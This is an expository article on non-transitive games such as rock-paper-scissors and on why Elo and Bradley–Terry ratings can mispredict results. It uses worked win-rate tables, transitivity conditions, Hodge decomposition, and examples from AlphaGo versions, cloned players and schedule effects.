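# Non-transitive games and the limits of single-number ratings

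## Strategies, win-rate tables and the Elo rating

A non-transitive game is one in which strategies can beat one another in a circle. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. These hands can't be ranked from best to worst, because whichever one was at the top would lose to one below it. Chess federations, sports analysts and developers of game-playing programs rank competitors by giving each a single number, most often an Elo rating, and use the difference between two competitors' ratings to predict the result of a match. How well this works depends on how closely the competition resembles rock-paper-scissors.

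A win-rate table covers every pairing of strategies. Each entry below is the probability that the hand on the left beats the hand at the top, with a draw counting as half a win.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A win-rate table, which game theorists also call a payoff matrix, lists each player's chance of beating each other player. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, define it as a table in which every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the two entries for any pair of players add up to 1. If one player has a 0.7 chance of beating another, the other has a 0.3 chance of winning. The second condition makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one side loses whatever the other gains.

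One player "beats" another when the entry is above 0.5, so winning 51 games in 100 is enough. Results are transitive when A beating B and B beating C always implies that A beats C. A cycle is a closed chain of players in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Bertrand and colleagues treat transitivity and cycles as two ends of a spectrum, with real games somewhere in between. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth hand that lost to the other three, its table would contain both a cycle of three and a clear loser.

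### Strategies, mixtures and equilibrium

A strategy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation that can arise in a game. A single throw of rock-paper-scissors has three strategies. The number grows quickly as a game gets more steps, and chess has too many strategies to list. Over two throws of rock-paper-scissors, a strategy has to specify a first hand and then a second hand for each of the three hands the opponent may have shown, which makes 3 × 27 = 81 strategies. Over three throws, it has to specify thirteen decisions (one at the start, three after the first throw and nine after the second), which makes 3^13 = 1,594,323 strategies.

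A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among strategies at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose someone throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can throw paper every time, scoring 1 against rock, 0.5 against paper and 0 against scissors, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625, so the mixture loses on average. If the player instead throws each hand a third of the time, every reply averages exactly 0.5, and so does every mixture of replies.

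That even mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In the two-player win-or-lose games discussed here, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy or mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. It may not be the best choice against a particular opponent. Against somebody who always throws rock, for example, the even mixture scores 0.5, while always throwing paper scores 1.

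### Players are not strategies

The rows of a win-rate table may stand for strategies or for players. A strategy never changes, but a chess player learns new openings, has bad days and adjusts to familiar opponents. A human player's row is therefore an average over the strategies that person used in the recorded games. A computer program with fixed code is closer to a single strategy (a mixed one, if the code draws random numbers). Bertrand and colleagues avoid the question by defining a player as a row of the table, and ratings are calculated the same way in either case.

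The choice of rows matters much more when someone draws conclusions about a game from a table. Suppose the members of a club only throw rock or paper. Their table has two rows, paper beats rock, and there is no cycle. Within the club, throwing paper every time is the Nash equilibrium. When a newcomer throws scissors, the table gains a cycle and always throwing paper is no longer an equilibrium, although the rules of the game have not changed. The set of all possible strategies can therefore be full of cycles even if the few strategies that people play can be ranked from weakest to strongest. The reverse can also happen, if the players in a sample beat each other in a cycle but most strategies in the game can be ranked.

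### How an Elo rating works

In 1959, the United States Chess Federation asked Arpad Elo, a physics professor at Marquette University in Milwaukee and a strong chess player, to help with its rating system. According to ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003), a player could gain points under that system while losing every game of a tournament. The American federation adopted Elo's replacement in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970.

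Elo (1978) explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that a rating should place competitors in the probable order of their strength and estimate how far apart they are. In a 1962 article, Elo called ratings "merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less," and did not think of them as an absolute measure. Elo told Babcock (1982), in *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo*, that the numbers are arbitrary and only the differences between them carry meaning.

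In the form now most common in research, the prediction for a player with rating a against a player with rating b is

probability that the first beats the second = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have a 0.5 chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that chance to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. The formula's scale of 400 was chosen for convenience. American chess already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and, according to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a scale of 400 gives a player who is one class ahead very nearly a 75% chance of winning.

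Elo himself calculated winning chances by assuming that a player's performances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. His results differ only slightly from those of the formula above. For a lead of 400 points, the conversion table in the regulations of FIDE (2023), which follows Elo's, gives 0.92, while the formula gives 0.91.

After a game, the rating moves according to how far the result departed from the prediction:

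new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score).

The score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how fast ratings move. Under the rules FIDE applied from March 2024, K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players rated under 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

When a player rated 1800 meets one rated 1600, the formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.76. If K is 20 for both and the higher-rated player wins, they gain 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points and their opponent loses 4.8. If the lower-rated player wins, they gain 15.2 points and their opponent loses 15.2. In a draw, the higher-rated player loses 5.2 points, because half a point is less than the expected 0.76. A player whose rating is too low will keep scoring above expectation and gaining points until the expected score matches their results.

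Elo ratings updated after each game depend slightly on the order of the games and never quite settle. With a complete set of results, one can instead compute all the ratings at once, choosing those that make the results most probable. These are fitted Elo ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that each Elo update is a small step towards the ratings that fit best.

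### Log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model

The Elo formula is simpler when written in log-odds. The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A player who wins with probability 0.75 has odds of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10. Conversely, a player with log-odds of −2 has odds of e to the power of −2, or about 0.135, and wins with probability 0.135 / 1.135, or about 0.12. An even game has log-odds of 0, and swapping the two players changes only the sign of the log-odds.

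| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Log-odds | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.16 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.91 |

On this scale, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and one unit of log-odds corresponds to about 174 points. The predicted log-odds therefore add up along any chain of players, which is a stronger assumption than transitivity.

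Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player a positive strength, and the probability that a player with strength s beats one with strength t is s / (s + t). Strengths of 3 and 1 make the first player a 75% favourite. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength by 400 gives their Elo rating. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the first version, which appeared in 1928 and dealt with chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

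A player who has won every game poses a problem for the model, since no finite strength makes a win certain. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite ratings: however one splits the field into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. (FIDE gets round the difficulty by treating a perfect score as a lead of 800 points.)

### Why fitted ratings follow total wins

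When ratings are fitted as well as possible to a set of results, each player's predicted wins equal their actual wins. This property determines much of what the ratings can and cannot record. If ratings are on the log-odds scale, raising one player's rating slightly while holding the others fixed changes the logarithm of the probability of the recorded results at a rate equal to the player's actual wins minus their predicted wins. At the best fit, no such change can improve the ratings, so the difference must be zero for every player. Balduzzi and colleagues prove the equivalent result for win-rate tables, where ratings fit best if and only if the predicted and observed entries in each row have the same sum.

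Now let everyone play everyone else equally often. If one player has a higher fitted rating than another, the formula predicts a better score for that player against every third opponent, and more than half the points in their own games. The higher-rated player therefore has the higher predicted total. Predicted totals equal actual totals, so that player also won more games. The ranking by fitted Elo rating is the ranking by total wins, and players with the same number of wins get the same rating. (With an uneven schedule the totals still match, but the ranking may not follow them, because one player may simply have played more games or met weaker opponents.)

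Hamilton and colleagues describe a tournament in which five teams each play one another once. The last column shows the fitted strengths converted to Elo points above the bottom teams.

| Team | Beat | Wins | Fitted strength | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 7.57 | 352 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 7.57 | 352 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 2.75 | 176 |
| D | E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

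Team A's predicted chances are 0.50 against B, 0.73 against C and 0.88 against each of D and E. Apart from rounding, they add up to 3, the number of games A won. But the ratings make A an 88% favourite against E, the only team A lost to. D and E also have equal ratings, although D's only win was over a bottom team and E's was over one of the leaders. Some people find this unfair, and some methods give more credit for beating a strong opponent. One that Hamilton and colleagues describe places E above both C and D. In sport, however, counting wins is the usual way to rank teams that have all played each other.

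The tournament contains a cycle in which A beat B, B beat E and E beat A. If all three results were reversed, every team would still have as many wins, and the fitted ratings would be exactly the same.

In rock-paper-scissors, each hand always beats one of the others and always loses to the other. If all pairings are equally common, each hand wins half its games, so all three get equal ratings. The formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, when the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Updating the ratings after each game gives nearly the same result. If each hand starts at 1500 with K at 20, and rock beats scissors, then paper beats rock, then scissors beats paper, rock and paper end on 1499.7 and scissors on 1500.6. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that Elo has no predictive power here, and they note that many different win-rate tables lead to identical ratings. Three players who settled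 every game by tossing a fair coin would also get equal ratings, but the 50% predictions would be correct for them.

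## What a single rating assumes about results

People who say they can rank a set of players may mean that the results contain no cycles, that a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, that log-odds add up along every chain of players, or only that the ranking is a useful guide on average. The Elo formula requires the log-odds to add up. Results that do so always meet the other three conditions, but results can also meet a weaker condition and fail a stronger one. Each row below gives three win rates for players A, B and C and shows which conditions hold.

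| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | No cycle (weak) | Moderate | Strong | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | no | no | no | no |

### Results without cycles

Statisticians call the absence of cycles weak stochastic transitivity ("stochastic" because it concerns probabilities, not single games). *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines it as follows: if one player has at least an even chance against a second, and the second has at least an even chance against a third, then the first has at least an even chance against the third. When results meet this condition, the players can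 be ranked, possibly with ties, so that nobody is the underdog against a lower-ranked player. No such ranking exists for the bottom row of the table, because C beats A 60% of the time.

Transitivity puts hardly any limit on the win rates. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) gives an example in which A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C only 51% of the time. The order A, B, C still puts the favorite first in every pairing. But someone who knew only the two lopsided win rates, and assumed that log-odds add up, would put A's odds against C at 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1.

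Moderate stochastic transitivity rules this example out, because it requires A's chance against C to be at least as large as the smaller of A's chance against B and B's chance against C. But it helps little in estimating win rates from data. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that under the weak or the moderate condition, the worst-case error of any estimate is almost as large as it would be with no assumption. A forecaster who knows that a game has no cycles therefore knows who the favourite should be, but very little about how large the favourite's advantage is.

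### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A has at least an even chance against B, and B against C, then A's chance against C is at least as large as both of those chances. When no pairing is exactly even, this is the same as requiring a higher-placed player to do at least as well as a lower-placed one against every opponent.

The row with 0.60, 0.90 and 0.60 breaks this rule without containing a cycle. It belongs to a family of three-player tables that Bertrand and colleagues use to distinguish transitivity from additivity. A has a 0.60 chance of beating each opponent, while B has a 0.40 chance against A and a 0.90 chance against C. If each pair plays once, A can expect 1.2 wins and B can expect 1.3. Since fitted Elo ratings follow total wins, B gets the higher rating even though A is favored against both opponents.

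This can't happen under the strong condition. If A does at least as well as B against every opponent, A's total is at least as high as B's, so counting wins recovers the correct order. Strong transitivity is much easier to exploit than the weaker conditions. Shah and colleagues showed that, in principle, one can estimate a table that satisfies it almost as accurately as one that follows an Elo-type formula, although the method they analysed needs an impractical amount of computation.

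Some evidence suggests that strong stochastic transitivity describes real choices better than one-number formulas do. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Ballinger and Wilcox tested several such formulas on human choices. The data were inconsistent with all of the formulas but usually consistent with strong stochastic transitivity. However, these experiments were on preferences and do not show that results in games behave the same way.

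### Additive log-odds

In the top row of the table, A beats B and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1 each, and A beats C with odds of 9 to 1. Odds multiply along the chain, so log-odds add: 1.099 + 1.099 ≈ 2.197. Three ratings spaced 191 Elo points apart reproduce all three win rates exactly.

The second row satisfies strong transitivity but isn't additive. It is the smallest case of a pattern that *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) simulates, in which the better player wins 60% of the time no matter how large the gap in rank. Additivity would give A odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against C, or a 69% chance. With three players the error is small. Fitted Elo ratings rank the players correctly and predict 57% for neighbours and 63% for A against C. The error grows with the number of players. In a field of ten, adding up the log-odds between neighbours would give the top player a 97%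 chance against the bottom one, when the true chance would still be 60%.

One could rescue this table by changing the formula. A curve that gave a 60% chance to any lead, however small, would fit it perfectly with one number per player. But some tables defeat every curve. Shah and colleagues describe four cars that buyers compare in pairs:

| Comparison | Chance of preferring the first car |
|---|---|
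| Car 1 or car 2 | 6/8 |
| Car 3 or car 4 | 5/8 |
| Car 1 or car 3 | 7/8 |
| Car 2 or car 4 | 8/8 |

Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 more often (6/8) than they prefer car 3 to car 4 (5/8). If each car had a single score, and a larger lead never lowered the chance of being chosen, car 1 would have to lead car 2 by more than car 3 leads car 4. Adding car 2's lead over car 3 to both sides shows that car 1 would also lead car 3 by more than car 2 leads car 4. Buyers would then prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as often as they prefer car 2 to car 4, but they actually do so less often.

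The preferences are still sensible. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always take the more economical car if it is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort. Fuel economy therefore decides between cars 2 and 4, which differ by 12, while comfort decides between cars 1 and 3, which differ by 8. There is no cycle, and car 1 is the best by every standard. But no single score can express that the deciding quality changes from one comparison to the next.

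### An order that is useful on average

Players can be ranked by their total wins against the whole field, whatever their win rates against each other. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study this method without assuming anything about those rates. By construction, a higher-placed player has a better chance than a lower-placed one of beating an opponent drawn at random from the field, but not necessarily of beating a particular opponent.

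Ranking players by a single rating can be useful even when there are cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55% of the time, and all three beat a fourth player, D, 90% of the time. Fitted Elo ratings put A, B and C level, with D below them. They predict the 90% win rate against D exactly. For games among A, B and C, they predict 50% instead of 55%, an error that would go unnoticed for most purposes.

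Tang and colleagues rejected the Elo formula on all eight datasets they tested, which ranged from online chess to votes on language models. In seven of the eight, a system that ranks players by one number still had the lowest prediction error, partly because most players in those datasets have too few games to support a more elaborate model. A rating can therefore forecast well even in a game that breaks its assumptions.

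### The triangle test

Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test of whether Elo ratings can reproduce a complete win-rate table. They can if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, of B beating C and of C beating A add up to zero.

If each log-odds is a difference between ratings, the sum around a triangle is (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which is zero. Conversely, if every triangle sums to zero, we can set one player A's rating to zero and rate every other player by their log-odds of beating A. These ratings match all of A's games by construction. For any other pair, B and C, the triangle through A sums to zero, so the log-odds of B beating C equal B's rating minus C's.

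In terms of probabilities, the test is whether the chances that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A have the same product as the chances of the three opposite results. In the additive row, the products are 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, which both equal 0.05625. For the table in which every favourite wins 60% of the time, they are 0.144 and 0.096, so it fails. Strang and colleagues call tables that pass "arbitrage free", because a gambler can't expect to profit by betting on results in a circle. The same rule holds in currency markets when changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars leaves a trader with the original sum.

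The proof used only the triangles that include one chosen player, so the others don't need to be checked. With ten players, that means checking 36 triangles instead of 120. Ten players have 45 pairings, but ratings provide only nine free numbers to describe them (ten ratings, less one because only differences matter). Additivity requires the other 36 numbers, the sums around those triangles, to be zero.

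Checking triangles is not enough if some pairs have never played. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, and the other two pairs never play. There are no triangles to check, yet no ratings could fit these results. When the table is incomplete, the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop, however long. Win rates must also be strictly between 0 and 1, because a certain win has infinite log-odds.

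### Splitting a table into a rating part and a cyclic part

Most real tables will fail the triangle test, if only slightly, so it is more useful to know how badly they fail. The Hodge decomposition measures this. Mathematicians developed it in geometry, and in fluid dynamics it splits a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that goes round in circles. Jiang, Lim and colleagues applied it to rankings in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), and Balduzzi and colleagues later used it to analyse win-rate tables for game-playing programs.

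If the table is complete and every pairing has equal weight, each player's rating is the sum of their log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of players. The difference between two players' ratings is the rating part of their log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

The rating part sums to zero around any triangle of players. The cyclic part sums to zero over each player's opponents, so it gives nobody an overall advantage. A table can be split into parts with these properties in only one way. The resulting ratings minimize the sum of squared errors from the observed log-odds.

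Take the bottom row of the first table, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. They sum to 2.639, a long way from zero. The ratings are:

- A: (0.847 − 0.405) / 3 = 0.147
- B: (1.386 − 0.847) / 3 = 0.180
- C: (0.405 − 1.386) / 3 = −0.327

The next table shows the split, with small discrepancies from rounding. Its last column gives the predictions of fitted Elo ratings.

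| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.70 | 0.847 | −0.032 | 0.880 | 0.50 |
| B against C | 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.507 | 0.880 | 0.60 |
| C against A | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.474 | 0.880 | 0.40 |

The cyclic part is the same on every edge of the triangle, a third of 2.639. This is always true with three players, because each player's surplus against one opponent has to balance their deficit against the other.

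The Elo column is calculated from total wins. If each pair plays once, A can expect 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 wins, B can expect 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and C can expect 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Fitted Elo therefore gives A and B the same rating, 70 points above C's, although A beats B 70% of the time. It also gives A a 60% chance of beating C, when the actual chance is 40%.

The Hodge ratings differ slightly from this and put B a little ahead of A, because they average log-odds, which gives B's 80% result against C more weight than a total of wins does. Balduzzi and colleagues describe Elo as essentially a uniform average of log-odds. That description is exact when the table is additive and approximate otherwise. Okahara and colleagues note that when there are cycles, fitting the Elo formula to wins and losses does not cleanly recover the rating part, even if the schedule is complete and balanced.

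The sum of 2.639 also measures how far the ratings depend on the schedule. If A and C never met, ratings could match the other two pairings perfectly, and A would finish 2.234 ahead of C. If A and B never met, B would finish first, C second and A last. If B and C never met, the order would be C, A, B. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that whenever a table isn't additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, no matter how many games the players complete.

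### Measuring how cyclic a game is

The squares of the rating part and the cyclic part add up to the squares of the original log-odds. In the worked example, the squared log-odds total 2.80, with 0.48 from the rating part and 2.32, or 83%, from the cyclic part. This cyclic share, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio, would be 0% for an additive table and 100% for one in which the ratings are all equal but the results are not. They regard a small cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking, and argue that when it is large, there is no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycles.

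Among other things, a single percentage leaves out how strong the cycle is. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the cyclic share is 100% whether each wins 51% or 99% of the time. Strang and colleagues prefer to report the absolute size of the cyclic part as well (the square root of the sum of its squared values), which is 0.07 for the weak cycle and 7.96 for the strong one.

A large cyclic part doesn't prove that a cycle exists, either. In the example with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51, the order A, B, C is right for every pairing, but the cyclic part has an absolute size of about 5.3, far more than in the cycle at 51%, and a share of 66%. The decomposition detects any departure from additivity, and a cycle is only one kind. With three players, a share above two thirds guarantees a cycle and a share of one third or less rules one out. For shares in between, one has to look at the table.

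The cyclic share also depends heavily on which players are in the table. Suppose a fourth player joins the worked example and loses to each of the others 95% of the time. The cyclic share falls from 83% to 8%, although A, B and C still beat one another in a circle. Lopsided games against weak opponents can therefore make the share low even when there is a cycle among the players whose ranking people care about.

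For the same reason, an overall figure does not show where the cycles are. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and on how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the expensive group. A ranking of all six foods would be reliable between the groups but not within them. To find where a ranking is unreliable, they divide a third of the sum around a triangle by the difference between two of its ratings. An absolute value above 1 means that the cyclic effect outweighs the rating gap for that pair. When they ranked six films from Netflix customers' scores, only *Witness* and *October Sky* exceeded this limit, and different ways of averaging the scores did rank those two films differently. In the worked example, all three pairs exceed it.

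Log-odds magnify results close to certainty. Raising a win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, so a few extreme entries can dominate the total, and those entries take the most games to estimate. Random errors add to the problem because they fall mostly on the cyclic part. By Strang and colleagues' formula, that part receives 80% of the effect of independent errors of equal size in a complete table of ten players, so an additive game will look somewhat cyclic in any limited sample.

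### Why adding up several skills does not help

Rating several skills separately still can't represent a cycle if the ratings are then combined in a weighted sum. A chess player could have separate ratings for openings, tactics and endgames, and a formula could multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that each player's sum is itself a single number, so a prediction from the difference between two sums is an ordinary Elo prediction. A cycle would require A's sum to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible however many skills are rated.

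Comparing the players skill by skill doesn't escape the argument, provided the differences are weighted and added. The weighted sum of the differences equals the difference between the weighted sums. What matters is whether something happens to the differences before they are combined. Consider three players with the following scores:

| | Openings | Tactics | Endgames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
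| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **C** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

With equal weights, all three tie, and any other fixed weights produce either ties or a ranking. Now suppose whoever is better at two of the three skills wins. A beats B on openings and tactics, B beats C on openings and endgames, and C beats A on tactics and endgames. The same nine scores produce a cycle because this rule counts a narrow advantage in a skill as much as a wide one.

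Similarly, the buyers of the four cars ignored comfort once the gap in fuel economy was large enough. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the general case, in which choices become systematically intransitive when objects have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. In a game, how much a skill matters may depend on the opponent. For example, a good defence is worth more against someone who attacks. To represent this, a formula has to let one player's numbers interact with the other's. Rating methods that add terms for the cyclic part do this.

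## How Elo ratings mislead when the assumptions fail

Fitting Elo to a set of results produces equally orderly ratings whether or not the log-odds add up. When they don't, the ratings can favour the wrong player in a pairing or rank players in the wrong order. They can also shift when someone adds a copy of a player or changes the schedule. Even so, Elo often predicts real games better than methods that assume less.

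### Wrong winners in a cycle

In 2016, DeepMind published results for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. AlphaGo combined a policy network, which proposes moves, a value network, which estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games. DeepMind also tested versions without one or two of these parts against older programs, such as the commercial program Zen. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues found a cycle in the results. The version with only the value network beat the version with only the policy network, the policy-network version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version.

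Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo. For the three programs in the cycle, the predictions compare with the results as follows:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Any ranking of three players in a cycle gets at least one pairing wrong, but ranking the value network first, the policy network second and Zen third would have got only one wrong. Elo puts the policy network first because fitted ratings follow total wins, and a lopsided matchup adds more to the favourite's total than a close one. If each pair plays once, the expected number of wins is 1.3 for the policy network, 1.1 for the value network and 0.6 for Zen.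 Ratings fitted to these three programs alone get the same two pairings wrong.

Part of the cycle may be luck. Tuyls and colleagues report between 63 and 133 games for several pairs of AlphaGo versions. If Zen and the value network were evenly matched and played 65 games, Zen would still score 60% or more about 7% of the time. Luck is much less likely to explain why the value network scored 70% against the policy network when Elo predicted 41%.

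Elo works better among the top-ranked programs. The full AlphaGo beat all the other programs, and Tuyls and colleagues found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone. The full program beat the version without a value network 95% of the time, and that version beat the one without rollouts 61% of the time. Adding the log-odds of these results gives the full program a 97% chance of beating the version without rollouts, but it won 99% of the time.

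Elo tends to predict well when skill differences are large, because a change in log-odds has little effect on a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose the cyclic part of a pairing adds 0.4 to one player's log-odds of winning. In an otherwise even game, this raises the player's chance from 50% to 60%, but a player who already has a 98.2% chance rises only to 98.8%. Hamilton and colleagues, in their 2024 work on intransitivity, also point out that a cycle hardly changes who wins most games when one player is almost certain to win anyway.

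### Wrong order without a cycle

Elo can also give a player who beats every opponent more than half the time a lower rating than one of those opponents. The three-player tables of Bertrand and colleagues show this most clearly when the best player's advantage is small. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and the order 1, 2, 3 is right for every pairing, but Elo can rank player 2 above player 1.

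| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

If each pair plays once, player 1 can expect 1.1 wins, player 2 can expect 1.4 and player 3 can expect 0.5. Fitted Elo therefore puts player 2 first, 77 points above player 1 and 231 above player 3. Its three predicted win probabilities are each wrong by 16 percentage points. The errors are the same size because the fit must match each player's expected total, so an error against one opponent has to be offset by an opposite error against the other.

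Suppose player 1 beats both opponents with probability g, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability d. Player 1's expected total score is 2g and player 2's is 1 − g + d, so Elo ranks player 2 first whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. If g is 0.55, d must exceed 0.65. If g is 0.60, d must exceed 0.80, and if g is two thirds or more, no value of d puts player 2 first.

As the field grows, a player can have a larger advantage over every opponent and still not be rated highest. In a field of ten, a player who beats each of the others 85% of the time can expect 7.65 wins from nine games. A second player who loses to the first 85% of the time but beats the other eight 99% of the time can expect 8.07 wins. Elo ranks the second player higher, although the first would be a heavy favourite in a match between them.

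Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. The second player is the right choice if a league wants to predict who will win the most games in a full round, but the first is the right choice if it wants to predict who would win a final.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a pentathlon. Competitor C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C beats both rivals head to head, but Elo gives A and C the same rating because each has six wins from ten comparisons. Voting theorists have long disagreed about such cases. Some voting rules would elect C because they always choose a candidate who beats every other head to head. Others, including the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, would tie A and C, as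 Elo does.

### Copies of a player

Fitted ratings depend on total wins against the field, so they also depend on who is in the field. Balduzzi and colleagues start with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three get equal ratings. They then add a copy of C that has the same win rates as C against A and B, and wins half its games against C.

| Player | Expected wins from three games | Elo points relative to C |
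|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | −90 |
| B | 1.99 | +90 |
| Each copy of C | 1.50 | 0 |

B now appears to be the best player and A the worst, although nobody's skill has changed. The ratings give B a 74% chance of beating A, but A beats B 99% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues average log-odds instead of fitting total wins, and their method puts B 200 points above C and A 200 below. Each further copy of C widens the gaps between the fitted ratings. With enough copies, B is almost 800 points above C and A almost 800 below.

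Clones can also spoil Elo's predictions when there is no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one player of each kind, fitted Elo ratings give A a 78% chance against C. Adding copies of B leaves the ranking correct, but with ten copies in the field the prediction falls to about 63%. A and C now play nearly all their games against copies of B, so the 90% result has little influence on the ratings. With enough copies, the prediction would fall to 57%, the value given by adding the log-odds of A beating B and B beating C.

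If the log-odds add up, clones do no harm, because the same ratings fit every pairing exactly however many copies there are. One extra copy also makes little difference in a large and varied field. The problem is most serious for computer programs, since a developer can enter dozens of near-identical versions of one program. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the problem can affect training methods that use Elo ratings to decide which programs to develop further. A program can rise in the ranking because the population contains many copies of an opponent it beats.

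### Who plays whom

For A and B, facing a second copy of C is the same as playing C twice as often, so changing the schedule can shift ratings in the same way as adding a clone. Hamilton and colleagues asked where Elo ratings end up if the players' win rates never change and each pair meets with a fixed probability. They looked for ratings at which every player's expected rating gain from the next game is zero.

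Games between two players tend to move their ratings toward the gap that their results justify. With several players, these adjustments can conflict, but there is provably exactly one set of ratings at which they balance, apart from adding the same number to every rating, as long as a chain of opponents connects every player to every other. Cycles therefore don't stop Elo ratings from settling, and a league might run for years without anybody noticing a problem.

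The ratings Elo settles on depend on the schedule unless the log-odds add up, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. The proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, so that only one chain links any two players. The difference between two players' ratings is then the sum of the log-odds along that chain. If the log-odds don't add up, two schedules can link the same players through chains with different sums, and so produce different ratings. Schedules that mix the pairings in other proportions produce infinitely many other sets of ratings.

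The effect can be large, as the three-player game without a cycle shows. With the same win rates, player 1 finishes 35 points above player 2 if players 1 and 3 never meet, but 477 points below player 2 if players 1 and 2 never meet.

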